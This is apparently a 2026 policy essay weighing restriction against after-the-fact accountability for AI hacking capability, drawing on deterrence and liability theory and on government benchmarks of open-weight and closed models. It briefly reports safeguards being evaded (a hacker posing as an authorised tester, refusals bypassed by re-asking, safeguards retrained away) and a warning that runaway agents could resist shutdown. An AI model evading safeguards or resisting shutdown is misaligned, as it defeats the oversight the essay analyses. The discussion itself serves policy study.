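# Accountability and prevention in governing AI hacking capability that cannot be contained

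## The argument for accountability when AI hacking capability cannot be contained

AI models that write software can also find flaws in other people's software and turn some of those flaws into working attacks. Policy writers call this offensive capability. A hospital testing its own network and a criminal breaking into it need much the same skill, so a government cannot ban the harmful capability and keep the useful one. It can limit who gets the skill, or it can leave access alone and hold people accountable for what they did with it. By 2026 many writers thought that limits on access were failing. That view leads easily, perhaps too easily, to the conclusion that accountability should replace them.

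How much anyone can limit a model's use depends on where it runs. A hosted model runs on its provider's computers. Users send it requests over the internet, and the provider can log a request, refuse it or close the account. Safeguards are measures that make a model refuse harmful requests or let a provider block them. An open-weight model is one whose parameters anyone can download, change and run privately. Gomes (2026) argues in *The Open-Weight Paradox* that such models are hard to regulate because anyone who downloads one can run and retrain it without continuing to depend on a provider. Retraining can remove the safeguards in minutes with a few dozen examples, and no provider logs how the model is used afterward.

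Either kind of model can drive an agent, a system that carries out a task by taking many actions on its own, such as reading files, running a program, and trying something else after seeing the result. The harness is the software that gives the agent its tools, memory and sequence of work, and it can matter more than the model. In *Restricting the Model, Missing the System*, Riegler, Schwall and colleagues (2026) built a pipeline around a very small model and found all nine weaknesses planted in a test program. When they removed the hand-made components, the same model found none that they could confirm by crashing the program.

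A chokepoint is a place everyone must pass through to get a capability, and where somebody can refuse them. The company that hosts a model is one, and the few firms that make advanced chips are another. Prevention, or restriction, means limiting who can obtain or use a capability before any harm occurs. Accountability means establishing after an event who did what, and making them answer for it. That requires attribution, which is identifying the person, organisation or state behind an attack. It helps if systems are auditable, meaning that an outsider can check afterwards what they did. Deterrence by punishment means that people hold back because they expect a penalty. Resilience, or deterrence by denial, means making attacks fail or do little damage, which also makes them less worth attempting.

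Computer scientists were contrasting prevention with accountability long before AI agents existed. *Accountability and Deterrence in Online Life* (Feigenbaum, Hendler and colleagues, 2011) describes a preventive approach as one in which people must prove they are authorised before they act. Under accountability, people can act first, and someone can later determine whether they broke a rule and make sure they face consequences if they did. Under a formal definition the paper discusses, an entity is accountable if any violation carries a nonzero probability of punishment. A one-in-a-million chance of punishment would meet that definition but deter hardly anyone.

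### The premises

The case for moving from prevention to accountability appears in compact form in Vibe Agent Making's *The Dual-Use Problem Is a Trust-Architecture Problem* (2026), an essay from April of that year. The publisher also offers the sort of product that the essay recommends, an open-source tool that keeps a tamper-evident log of an agent's actions (a record built so that people can detect later changes to it). An interested party can still be right, and the steps are clear enough to check. Reduced to premises, they run like this:

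1. Hacking skill arises from general progress in coding, so a developer cannot build a very good programmer and leave the hacker out.
2. Substitutes and copies spread. Rival developers reach the same skill, and open-weight models follow.
3. So no chokepoint lasts.
4. Restriction then burdens defenders more than attackers, since defenders obey the rules.
5. So governance should stop asking who has the capability and ask whether people can prove how they used it.

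Researchers at Anthropic, the model's developer, support the claim about general progress. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) write that the company did not explicitly train the model to hack, and that the skill emerged "as a downstream consequence of general improvements in code, reasoning, and autonomy". But the essay's headline figure is wrong. Vibe Agent Making says the model found a seventeen-year-old flaw in the FreeBSD operating system for under $50, whereas Carlini and colleagues give that price for a different bug, in OpenBSD, and for one lucky run out of a thousand. The whole search cost just under $20,000 and produced several dozen other findings. The realistic price is therefore up to 400 times higher, which hardly damages the premise, because a competent criminal gang can find $20,000.

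Copies should spread even though the cost of building the best model keeps rising, because any fixed level of capability gets cheaper to reach every year. Toner draws this distinction in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*. Reaching a given level for the first time may take a world-class computing cluster, but a couple of years later a gaming chip in a laptop will often be enough. Regulators concerned with the frontier can watch a few enormous projects, but to stop novices from attacking a power grid they would have to restrict a fixed level of skill that more and more people can afford. Toner compares this to a world in which a nuclear weapon needs less and less uranium, until inspectors have to worry about anyone with a large enough plot of land.

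Even so, some delay remains. Vibe Agent Making concedes this when it discusses a test in which small models spotted the FreeBSD flaw after someone gave them the relevant piece of code. According to the essay, the ability to search a whole codebase, link several flaws and produce a weapon without supervision had not yet become a commodity. That autonomous capability is more dangerous, and access to it was still restricted in April 2026.

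The claim that no chokepoint lasts is stronger than the claim that no model stays unique, and it has serious opponents. The case for physical control in Just Security rests on computing power, because a handful of firms make the specialised chips and a few cloud providers deliver them. Leicht goes further in *Locked Down*, and thinks states failed to contain encryption because it was too elusive to control, whereas AI needs centralised infrastructure, huge investment and official goodwill. A government that controlled the best systems could also use them to watch for imitators and widen its lead. Leicht does not welcome this but expects something like it.

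Toner's distinction narrows the disagreement somewhat. Chip controls may well limit who can build a frontier cluster, but they are useless against someone with eight processors in a basement. A chokepoint can therefore remain for the newest capability after it has disappeared for last year's. How much that helps depends on whether attackers can still use last year's capability to break into today's systems, and so on how quickly defenders repair them.

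The claim about burdens is the weakest of the five as a general rule. Vibe Agent Making takes it from the American export controls on cryptography, and Nathan Lambert makes a related point in Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*, that a broad policy against open models could leave cybersecurity less prepared. But restrictions differ. Under Project Glasswing, which Anthropic (2026) announced in April, selected defenders got the model first, and security teams can now apply for one of three tiers of access. This arrangement favours defenders who have access but fails the far larger number who don't. In *‘Dangerous’ AI Models Are Coming No Matter What*, Chris Wysopal, a cofounder of the security firm Veracode, leaves the matter open, asking whether any specific restriction meaningfully reduces the risk or mainly slows down defenders.

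### From failed restriction to working accountability

Suppose all of that holds and restriction fails. The essay then draws its conclusion in one sentence: "If there are no chokepoints, the only remaining lever is the accountability layer." But the failure of restriction does not show that accountability would work, even if accountability were the only option left. There is also another option, since people can repair their systems.

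Vibe Agent Making recommends that people who build agents provide a verifiable identity for each agent, a signed record of every action, a statement of what the agent had permission to do, and logs that the agent cannot rewrite. The essay says that "None of this prevents misuse," but that these measures will make honest work distinguishable from attack, much as certificate authorities let a website prove who runs it without stopping criminals from using encryption.

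A model's task looks the same whether it is finding a flaw for the system's owner or for a thief. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, describes a hacker who told two hosted models that the work was an authorised security test. Over more than 1,000 sessions, one model flagged a single violation and the other flagged nine, and the hacker got past those with gentler wording. A signed record of who had authorised what would at least have given someone a way to check the hacker's claim.

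But the essay conflates two kinds of proof, exoneration and attribution. A security tester whom a client accuses of doing damage can use a log to show what the agent touched, and has a reason to keep one. The owner of a hacked server needs to find out who did it, but the attacker kept no log or deleted it, and a missing log doesn't identify anyone. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) proposes identifiers and activity logs for agents, but designs them around the companies that run agents for customers, and acknowledges that a malicious actor could run a downloadable agent to avoid detection.

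The premise that AI hacking capability cannot be contained is meant to show that accountability is necessary, but it also makes accountability harder. Farrell and Newman (2019) argue in *Weaponised interdependence* that control over the hubs of an economic network lets a state both see what passes through (the "panopticon effect") and shut others out (the "chokepoint effect"). Similarly, a company that hosts a model can log its users and refuse them service, but once users run the model on their own computers, the company can do neither. As chokepoints disappear, there are therefore fewer places from which anyone could observe misuse.

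The computer scientist Butler Lampson had already encountered this problem. *Retroactive Security* (Lampson, 2013) argues that people should deal with breaches after they happen instead of trying to prevent them, because burglars stay out of houses for fear of jail, not because of the lock. Yet his earlier column, *Usable Security*, admits that culprits are hard to find online. It proposes accepting dangerous inputs only from parties whom somebody can punish, which it calls "a form of access control". *Retroactive Security* also keeps some access control, in a coarser form.

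In older successes, too, somebody knew who the users were before anything went wrong. *Information Accountability*, a 2008 article on privacy and copyright, holds up the American credit bureaus as a model. The law lets them collect a great deal of data, restricts what anyone may do with it, and penalises breaches. The scheme has lasted for decades, but it governs companies that regulators can find and fine. In an example from Feigenbaum and colleagues, a doctor opens another practice's records in an emergency by presenting a medical ID. Auditors review the access later, and the doctor could lose their licence for misusing it.

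The objection has limits, because attackers leave traces on the victim's network, rent servers, and, if they want money, have to collect it somewhere. Investigators can follow these leads even if they never learn which model an attacker used. That may be enough for some accountability, though it looks more like ordinary detective work than the infrastructure of signed agent records the essay describes.

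### Other conclusions from the same premises

Someone who accepts that copies always spread can still want restriction for the sake of delay. Toner calls the gap between the best models and the widely available ones an "adaptation buffer", a period in which defenders know what attackers will soon be able to do. Carlini and colleagues give the same reason for the limited release of Mythos Preview, though delay has value only if defenders use it. Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer*, which attacks the American export controls of June 2026, concedes that such controls provide "friction and time" but objects that "friction is not safety". Toner would not really disagree, and warns that fast progress could leave too little time for the repairs.

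The argument for buying time depends on resilience, which some writers think matters more than either restriction or accountability. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) defines adaptation as reducing the harm expected from a given spread of a given capability. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, Kapoor and Narayanan attribute the internet's survival of earlier waves of attack to rewards for people who report bugs, better browsers, automated testing and faster patching. Fuzzers, programs that feed software large numbers of inputs until it crashes, found flaws faster than any human could, and they became a standard defensive tool even though attackers could download them too. Patching also has a considerable advantage over accountability, because a patched server resists even attackers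 who are never identified. But schools, hospitals and small agencies must all do the work, and Kapoor and Narayanan call the American government's record on resilience underwhelming. They accept that restriction might help in the short run.

The best-known official text on the subject is on this side of the argument. On 22 June 2026 the heads of the Five Eyes cyber security agencies (2026), from Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States, warned business leaders that AI would transform attack and defence within months. They wrote that "breaches will occur" and advised organisations to expose fewer systems, patch faster, replace unsupported equipment, tighten access and rehearse their response.

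Uren reads this as a concession that governments can no longer keep offensive capability in benign hands. The agencies may believe that, but they did not write it. Their statement does not mention containing models, open weights or export controls, and its advice to prepare for breaches would make equal sense if restrictions only slowed attackers down. The timing also weakens Uren's reading. As Riegler and colleagues recount, the United States had suspended foreign access to two Anthropic models earlier that month and did not lift the order until 30 June, so one of the five governments was trying containment on the day its officials signed. The statement does not support the case for accountability either. It uses the word once, in a list of things for leaders to assess in their own organisations, and does not mention identifying or punishing attackers. Uren does not argue for accountability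 and ends by calling for tighter security across government and business.

A last group treats all these measures as complements. Riegler and colleagues call restricting a model "necessary but not sufficient", and would give whoever builds the harness a duty to assess the danger. Gomes matches threats to controls in hardware, software, institutions and liability law, finds that no single layer covers them all, and notes that liability influences commercial actors but does not address non-commercial misuse. This is probably the easiest position to defend, but it involves a trade-off. Gomes also notes that customers turned away by a monitored service may move to an unmonitored one, so restriction can reduce the visibility that accountability needs. The evidence for that shift is weaker for attackers than for ordinary users. Gomes cites, among other evidence, a survey in which 69% of 302 cybersecurity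 leaders knew or suspected that employees were using prohibited AI tools, but employees' willingness to break workplace rules is a poor guide to how criminals would behave.

Choosing among these positions requires facts that the argument does not supply. The first is whether any chokepoint remains, for which level of skill, and for how long. The second is whether anyone can prove what an AI system did when the person running it does not want it proved and, if so, whether the prospect of proof deters would-be attackers. The third is whom the law can reach, since the culprit may be a company with assets, a teenager who is judgment-proof (unable to pay for the harm, and so little moved by liability), or an intelligence service in a country that will never hand anyone over.

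## Theory: when punishment after harm can replace control beforehand

Economists and political scientists have studied for decades when the threat of punishment is enough to stop people from doing harm. Their models simplify a great deal, but they show what would have to be true for accountability to replace restriction.

### The price of an attack

Becker (1968), in *Crime and Punishment*, treats crime as a choice like any other. People offend if they expect more from the offence than from the best other use of their time. For someone who is indifferent to risk and gives up nothing else by offending, the threat works when

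chance of punishment × penalty > gain.

Suppose a break-in would earn a criminal $50,000, and a conviction would cost them the equivalent of $1 million in fines, lost earnings and years in prison. A 5% chance of punishment makes the expected penalty $50,000, and any higher chance should deter them. At 0.5%, the expected penalty is only $5,000, so the criminal gains $45,000 on average. Deterrence depends on how likely the criminal thinks punishment is, which may differ a good deal from the measured rate of arrest and conviction.

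Raising the penalty to $10 million would cost the state less than hiring investigators, but it would restore the balance only for offenders who have $10 million to lose, and few do. Prison sentences are also limited, because they can't last longer than a life. Becker reports a common view among people with judicial experience that raising the chance of punishment deters more crime than raising its severity, and adds that none of the prominent theories explains why. One possible reason is that some criminals like to gamble. If the state doubles the chance of punishment and halves the penalty, the average penalty per offence stays the same, but offending becomes less of a gamble and so appeals to them less.

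Most hacking attempts fail and each one costs money, so the condition must include the success rate and the cost per attempt before it can cover AI. If one attempt in ten succeeds, a $50,000 prize is worth an average of $5,000 per attempt. If the skilled labour for each attempt costs $4,800, the average profit is $200, and a 0.02% chance of the $1 million penalty is enough to cancel it. If an AI agent does the same work for $100, the profit rises to $4,900. With the same prize and penalty, the chance of punishment then has to reach 0.49%, about 25 times as high, to cancel the profit.

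Cheaper attempts also put new victims at risk. Herley (2016), in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, argues that criminals who prey on internet users have limited gains and real costs, so they can make only the attacks they expect to profit from. Someone who attacks people one at a time needs victims of above-average value, and *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* points out that fewer than 2% of Americans have above-average wealth. Everyone else is partly protected because they aren't worth attacking. In the example above, leaving punishment aside, a criminal who pays $4,800 per attempt will ignore any prize below $48,000. At $100 per attempt the cut-off falls to $1,000, and many dental practices and small shops are worth more than that.

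Just Security's *When AI Runs the Operations* predicts the same for far larger operations. It anticipates agents that could carry out, from start to finish, work that now takes tens of experienced hackers several months and at least a million dollars. An attacker could use such an agent against a whole sector at once. But labour is only one of the costs of crime. Thieves still have to launder the money, and anyone who can get in through old, unpatched flaws gains little from an AI that finds new ones.

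The effect of many attempts on the chance of punishment is less obvious. Each attempt may leave evidence, and if each carried an independent 0.5% risk of getting caught, someone who made 1,000 attempts would have a 99% chance of being caught at least once. But the risks are unlikely to be independent, since one good disguise can cover the whole campaign, and prison sentences don't grow in proportion to the number of victims. Investigators also have limited capacity. In Becker's model, the number of convictions equals the number of offences times the chance of conviction, so if AI multiplies offences by ten, the authorities must win ten times as many convictions to keep that chance the same.

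### Liability or safety rules

Becker's model deals with deliberate offences, but much of the harm that AI agents do will be accidental, and there the aim is to make people take enough care. A government can require precautions beforehand (regulation) or make people pay for harm afterwards (liability). Shavell (1983), in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, lists four factors that determine which works better: whether the authorities or the private parties know more about the risk, whether the injurer could pay for the harm in full, whether the injurer might never face a lawsuit, and what each system costs to administer. Liability has the advantage when people know their own risks better than officials do. It is also often cheaper to administer, because courts get involved only after harm has occurred. The main reason to prefer regulation is that some injurers cannot pay in full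 or cannot be traced.

Shavell models the argument mathematically in a companion paper, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983). Ideally, a firm would keep spending on precautions until another dollar prevented only a dollar of expected harm. Under liability, it counts only the damages it expects to pay, which equal the chance of a lawsuit multiplied by the harm or the firm's assets, whichever is smaller.

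Suppose a company runs AI agents to test its customers' networks, and an agent could stray into a network it has no permission to touch and do $100 million of damage. The company has $20 million, and there is only an even chance that anyone would trace the damage to it, so it will behave as though the harm were $10 million. If spending x million dollars on precautions cuts the chance of such an accident to 1/(1 + x), the company ought to spend $9 million, which would leave a 10% chance. It will actually spend about $2.2 million, which leaves a 32% chance. This is the judgment-proof problem. Such a company will also take on too much risky work, and it has little reason to buy insurance, because part of the premium would cover damage that it would never have to pay for.

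Rules don't have this problem, but a regulator who can't see how dangerous each firm is has to set one standard for all of them. Suppose half of the firms in this business could do $100 million of damage and half could do only $16 million. A standard based on the average, $58 million, would require everyone to spend $6.6 million. That is too little for the dangerous firms and more than twice the $3 million that makes sense for the others.

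Shavell therefore recommends combining regulation and liability in most cases. If victims always sued and the dangerous firms each had $80 million, liability alone would push those firms to spend $7.9 million, so the regulator could relax the standard for everyone without making the dangerous firms less careful. But the combination works only if liability is strong enough to affect what firms spend. With $20 million in assets and an even chance of escaping suit, the dangerous firms would never spend more than the standard required, so liability would add nothing. Liability by itself is enough only when injurers can always pay and always face suit. In *Corrective Taxation versus Liability*, Shavell (2011) similarly recommends full liability, with a tax to make up for the injurers who escape it.

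Software companies mostly fall in this middle ground. A company knows its own agents better than an inspector would, and it can be sued and has money to pay damages. A court also has to examine only the agents that go wrong, whereas a licensing office would have to examine all of them. But companies don't know about every danger. Shavell extends the model to a case where the regulator has information about a danger common to every firm, and a government agency that sees attacks across a whole economy may be in that position. Even a large firm can do more damage than it could pay for, and when a faulty product does a little harm to each of thousands of customers, perhaps none of them will sue. So there is a good case for holding software companies liable and also setting minimum safety rules for the most dangerous work.

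Liability does badly on every count against a criminal who downloads an open-weight model. The criminal knows the plan better than any official, but that knowledge is useful only in someone who wants to avoid the harm. The criminal probably can't pay and may well never be found, and an investigation across several countries costs a lot. These weaknesses would favour rules if people had to meet the standard before they could engage in the activity, as Shavell's model assumes, but nobody can impose that condition on a program running on a private computer.

 

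When anonymity and poverty make rules ineffective against a criminal, they mostly make liability ineffective too. The theory suggests either focusing on someone whom rules or liability can still influence, such as the developer deciding whether to release the model, or making the victim's systems harder to break into.

A state that attacks another knows what it is doing and could afford to pay damages, but no court can easily make it pay and no regulator has authority over it. Punishment has to come from other governments as sanctions, indictments or retaliation, and it risks a wider conflict. *Deterrence and Dissuasion in Cyberspace* lists three other ways to discourage such attacks: good defences, economic ties that would make an attack hurt the attacker too, and norms. Uncertainty about who was responsible weakens punishment but does not greatly weaken any of these three.

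### Deciding whom to blame

Suppose investigators start with a 10% suspicion that a certain group carried out an attack. They then find evidence that would point to the group 90% of the time if it were guilty and 10% of the time if it were innocent. Out of 100 such cases, the evidence would point to the group in 9 of the 10 where it is guilty and 9 of the 90 where it is innocent, so the chance that the group did it is only 50%. A second, independent piece of evidence of the same quality would raise the chance to 90%. But an attacker who has copied another group's tools may also have rented servers in the places that group uses, and then the second clue adds very little.

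Whether 50% is enough depends on how bad it would be to punish the wrong party. *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020) models this as a game with one defender and several potential attackers. At most one attacker gets an opportunity to attack, and decides whether to take it. The defender sees an imperfect signal, updates its suspicions as in the example above, and chooses whether to retaliate. It gains something by hitting the guilty party and pays an extra cost if it hits an innocent one. If the gain is a quarter of that cost, the defender retaliates only when it is more than 75% sure.

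A group judged 50% likely to be responsible therefore goes unpunished. If its attacks never leave stronger evidence, its chance of punishment is zero rather than one half. People often estimate deterrence by multiplying the penalty by the chance of a correct attribution, which can greatly overstate it.

When one attacker becomes more active, the defender grows more suspicious of that attacker and less suspicious of everyone else, so the others can attack more safely. Baliga and colleagues give the example of the 2018 Winter Olympics. According to American authorities, Russian military intelligence attacked the opening ceremony through North Korean internet addresses. North Korea was already a plausible culprit because of its earlier hacking. AI might make hiding easier if many groups run the same downloadable model in the same public harness, because their attacks could look alike.

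Better detection usually helps deterrence, but Baliga and colleagues construct a case in which it destroys deterrence altogether. Iran is the defender, and Israel and Saudi Arabia are the potential attackers. Iran retaliates only when it is more than 75% sure who attacked. At first, it misses a third of Israeli attacks. The rest produce a signal that leaves Iran 76% sure that Israel attacked. A different signal comes only from Saudi attacks, so Iran can be certain who was responsible. It therefore retaliates after both signals. Under these conditions, Israel attacks in 80% of its opportunities and Saudi Arabia in 50%.

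Then Iran learns to detect the Israeli attacks it used to miss, but they look Saudi. An attack that looks Saudi no longer proves Saudi guilt, so Iran stops retaliating for such attacks, and Saudi Arabia starts attacking at every opportunity. More of the attacks that look Israeli are now really Saudi, so Iran's confidence that they are Israeli also falls below 75%. Iran stops retaliating entirely, even though it detects more attacks than before, and both countries attack whenever they can.

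Greater certainty can also backfire. Suppose the United States discovers a snippet of code that only North Korean hackers use. If an attack then comes from a North Korean server but doesn't contain the snippet, North Korea seems less likely to be responsible than it would have before the discovery, so the United States may hesitate where it would once have retaliated.

Baliga and colleagues show that this can happen, but not how often. Their results depend on attackers knowing roughly how good the defender's detection is, and they assume that the defender will want to retaliate once it is sure. In every case their model covers, detecting more attacks strengthens deterrence if the defender identifies the new ones correctly, and so does reducing false alarms. One false alarm came in 2018, when the Democratic National Committee told the FBI about an apparent Russian attempt on its voter database.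 The Michigan Democratic Party had hired the hackers as a test.

That case matters for the signed agent records that Vibe Agent Making recommends. By clearing honest testers, the records would leave fewer innocent explanations for the remaining attacks. This may help deterrence somewhat, even though the records would not show who was responsible. The size of the effect depends on how often investigators confuse tests with attacks, which is probably not their main difficulty.

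A government can also do better by deciding in advance how it will respond. In the model, this means retaliating harder after some clear attacks and sometimes less after ambiguous ones, and concentrating on the adversaries whose behavior a threat is most likely to change, who need not be the most aggressive. *The Case for a Cyber Deterrence Plan that Works*, a plain-language version of the argument, warns that focusing on China and Russia and hitting back hard after every attack would tempt others to be more aggressive.

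Lindsay (2015), in *Tipping the Scales*, is more hopeful about deterring major attacks. A government that fails to deter minor attacks may still deter major ones, because it will spend far more on finding whoever attacked a valuable target, and because an ambitious intrusion gives the attacker more chances to make a mistake. Capable AI agents could weaken the second reason by carrying out complicated intrusions with fewer people and fewer mistakes, but they would not change a government's willingness to pay for an investigation. However, governments' own statements are a poor guide to how well they can identify attackers, since, as Edwards (2017) notes, countries that want to deter attacks have an incentive to overstate their skill at attribution.

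### Harm that nobody can repay

Deterrence doesn't prevent all crime, and societies tolerate this because they can usually absorb the damage. For example, a company can restore its files from backups, an insurer can cover the losses, and the police may catch the thief next time. The case for relying on punishment afterward is weaker when the harm is harder to undo.

A pandemic is the usual example of a harm that the threat of punishment cannot prevent reliably enough. If 10,000 people could start one and the threat deterred 99.9% of them, that would be an extraordinary success for any criminal law, but ten people would remain, each able to do far more damage than a thief. A related difficulty arises in Shavell's model because someone with $10 million faces the same maximum payment whether an outbreak kills a thousand people or ten million. No payment would compensate the dead. Shavell concludes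 that activities with significant hazards to health or the environment should face direct constraints.

Most cyberattacks are much closer to theft than to a pandemic, so accountability looks more plausible for them. But an attack that stops a hospital from treating patients can kill people, and one that damages a power grid could do so on a large scale. How plausible accountability is depends more on the nature of the harm than on whether it came through a computer.

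### Attackers who cannot be deterred

Some attackers gain more from an attack than they would lose from any available penalty, and in the model of Baliga and colleagues they attack no matter how good attribution is. Others want to be identified, such as a political group that wants credit or a teenager who wants to impress friends. Becker's formula can include them because it counts income from an offence as "monetary plus psychic". If identification brings both a reward and a penalty, it deters only to the extent that the penalty exceeds the reward. When the reward is larger, better attribution makes the attack more attractive.

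Accountability can still limit the harm such people do. Prison stops a hacker from attacking for a while, even if the threat of it did not deter them. Seizing servers and money can interrupt a campaign. But these measures usually come after at least one attack, so they help most against people who would otherwise have gone on to commit many small ones.

Just Security warns that operators could lose control of a capable agent through a design flaw, sabotage or unexpected interactions between agents, and that the agent might acquire computing power and resist attempts to switch it off. Nobody has shown that such an agent would respond to a legal penalty, and it has no assets for a court to take unless it has acquired some. The threat of punishment therefore has to deter people before they build or launch the agent. They would face a similar decision to the network-testing company about how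 much to spend on preventing an accident that could cost far more than they own. For high-risk government operations, Just Security recommends control beforehand, through a documented risk assessment, executive-level approval, and technical means of monitoring and stopping the agent.

### Making punishment reach further

Supporters of accountability have answers to several of these problems. One is strict liability, under which people pay for the harm they cause even if they were careful. A victim would not have to prove that a developer was negligent when an agent did something nobody expected, and the developer would have to consider whether the project was worth the risk. Strict liability doesn't help much against someone with no money, and in that case it can even work less well than a negligence rule, because taking proper care frees a firm from liability under negligence but only makes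 a payment less likely under strict liability.

Compulsory insurance is a more direct way to cover losses that the injurer cannot pay for. The insurer also has reason to charge reckless customers more or insist on precautions. It might struggle if one flaw caused losses for thousands of policyholders at once. A more basic difficulty is that somebody has to check that people are insured before they act and stop those who aren't, so compulsory insurance needs its own chokepoint. It would suit companies that sell access to agents or run them for customers, but not ransomware gangs, which will not buy it.

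Punishing failed attempts is more useful against criminals. Suppose again that one attempt in ten succeeds, and that investigators identify the person behind 5% of attempts, successful or not. If the law punishes only successes, each attempt carries a 0.5% chance of punishment and an expected penalty of $5,000. Punishing failures as well raises the chance to 5% and the expected penalty to $50,000, without increasing the sentence. Agents that try thousands of times leave plenty of failures to investigate, though victims often have little reason to report an attack that did nothing. An honest security test can also look much like a failed attack, so prosecutors would need a reliable way to tell them apart to avoid adding to the false alarms that weaken deterrence.

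When harm is irreversible, punishment has to come even earlier, during preparation. A law against assembling a dangerous pathogen can work before anyone is infected, but only if someone can notice the work under way, such as a supplier who checks orders or a laboratory that records what its staff do.

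## Measurements and past episodes: how much restriction still achieves

In AI hacking, the company hosting the model is usually the one that could notice such preparation, but only until attackers can run an equally good model privately. How long that takes therefore matters a lot.

### How far open-weight models lag behind

The best measurements come from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that has tested the hacking skills of AI models since 2023. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) matches two recent open-weight models with older closed models that had about the same scores, and counts the months between their release dates.

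They used two kinds of test. One was a set of 70 narrow tasks, such as reverse-engineering a program or attacking a website. Someone who knows little about security, such as a data analyst, could do the easiest tasks, while the eight hardest normally require at least ten years' experience. The other was a simulated company network called The Last Ones, with about 20 machines, in which a complete attack takes 32 steps. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete the attack.

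GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June, did about as well on the narrow tasks as Anthropic's Opus 4.6, which was four months older. On the simulated network, it got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI therefore estimates that open-weight models trail by 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for those released between January and September 2025.

The simulated networks test the whole break-in, which is what a criminal needs, but the evidence from them is weaker. AISI has only a few of these networks, and when a model gets stuck partway, the testers can't tell whether it lacked the skill for the next step or lost track of a long plan. The two kinds of test can also give very different results. DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese model, was five months behind on the narrow tasks, but on the network it did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was seven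 months older and had not been a leading model for hacking.

Other testers get similar figures. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, also rates the model equal to Opus 4.6 at hacking, but equal only to GPT-5.2, from December 2025, in general ability. In May, CAISI (2026) judged DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind in general ability. Aspen Digital reports that XBOW, a company that runs automated break-in tests, thought GLM-5.2 would have been the next Mythos if it had come out half a year earlier. For some jobs there is no lag, and SC Media UK reports that the security company Semgrep found GLM-5.2 better than Claude Opus and GPT-5.5 at spotting a common website flaw that lets visitors open other people's records by changing a reference number.

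Open-weight models are also cheaper. At the developers' advertised prices, a full-length run on the simulated network cost about $85 with either Opus 4.5 or Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. On narrow tasks that both models in a pair always solved, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task against $6.12 for GLM-5.2, and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 against $0.28 for DeepSeek. For the price of one network run with Opus 4.5, someone could make about 70 with DeepSeek. Attempts that cheap can be worth making even if nearly all fail. However, these prices are for using the developer's own servers, where the developer could keep logs. DeepSeek occasionally refused a task, but this hardly hindered AISI's testers, who simply asked again.

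The figure of "4 to 7 months" describes a past gap, not how long open-weight models will take to match the newest closed ones. The best open-weight model in June had caught up with closed models from the previous November or February. In April, two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, had made some of the largest jumps that AISI had ever seen. AISI warns that its figures don't predict whether open-weight models will repeat those jumps.

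The first real test of this was Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released on 16 July. Moonshot has since published the weights (TechInformed). In a joint evaluation with AISI, CAISI (2026) found that Kimi K3 reached step 17 of The Last Ones on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the whole attack in one run out of ten. Mythos Preview was the first model to do that, in April, so by this measure the lag was only about three months.

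The results are much less alarming on ExploitBench, which tests whether models can turn 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine into working attacks. The worst outcome for a victim is arbitrary code execution, which lets the attacker run any program. The best closed models achieved it on an average of 20 flaws, and Kimi K3 on none. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that Kimi K3 was the first open-weight model to solve any of the company's multi-stage attack scenarios, which closed models had first managed in early 2026, but that it produced no verified solution in open-ended research on real targets. So by midsummer open-weight models could at least occasionally carry out a whole attack on a small, badly defended network, but they were still poor at writing the most valuable exploits.

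The Decoder suggests that distillation, which means training one model on another's answers, may explain that weakness. The US science adviser Michael Kratsios has accused Moonshot of copying from Anthropic in this way. If he is right, restriction could slow down the copies too, because a developer cannot train on answers it never gets. But nobody outside these companies knows how much of their progress comes from copying, so I would not base a policy on that possibility.

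Closed models have meanwhile become more capable. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes Zero Energy, a simulated network that AISI built with good security and no deliberate way in. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra gained control of its research systems in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. A typical run with GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, no human defenders were watching, one important Windows protection was off, and a misconfigured router gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. If open-weight models stay 4 to 7 months behind closed ones, which is very uncertain, one will do the same in the first half of 2027.

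Downloading a model is also easier than running it. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, which even at half a byte each would fill 1.4 terabytes of memory, far more than a laptop has. A criminal gang could rent enough machines, perhaps under a false name. The rental company, like a model's host, could refuse service or keep records, although it would normally know much less than the host, which can read the requests.

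### How much of the skill is in the model

These tests mostly treat hacking skill as a property of the model. Riegler and colleagues, most of whom work at the Norwegian research organisation Simula, designed an experiment to find out how much of that skill comes from the harness. Their model had 1.2 billion parameters, less than 1/2,000 of Kimi K3's total. The target was a program of about 550 lines, in which they had planted nine different kinds of flaw and some harmless code that looked dangerous.

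In the first stage of the full pipeline, pattern-matching rules marked suspicious code, and several copies of the model examined it in different roles. In the second, a fuzzer ran the program on inputs the researchers wrote by hand and on variations the model generated, while AddressSanitizer, a standard tool, detected memory errors. The pipeline found all nine flaws in about four minutes on an ordinary laptop.

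The researchers then removed the rules, the handwritten inputs and a step that tidied up the model's labels. On its own, the model pointed to two of the nine flawed lines and correctly named the type of flaw in one of them. It didn't crash the program through any of the nine. Some of the inputs it proposed were placeholder text.

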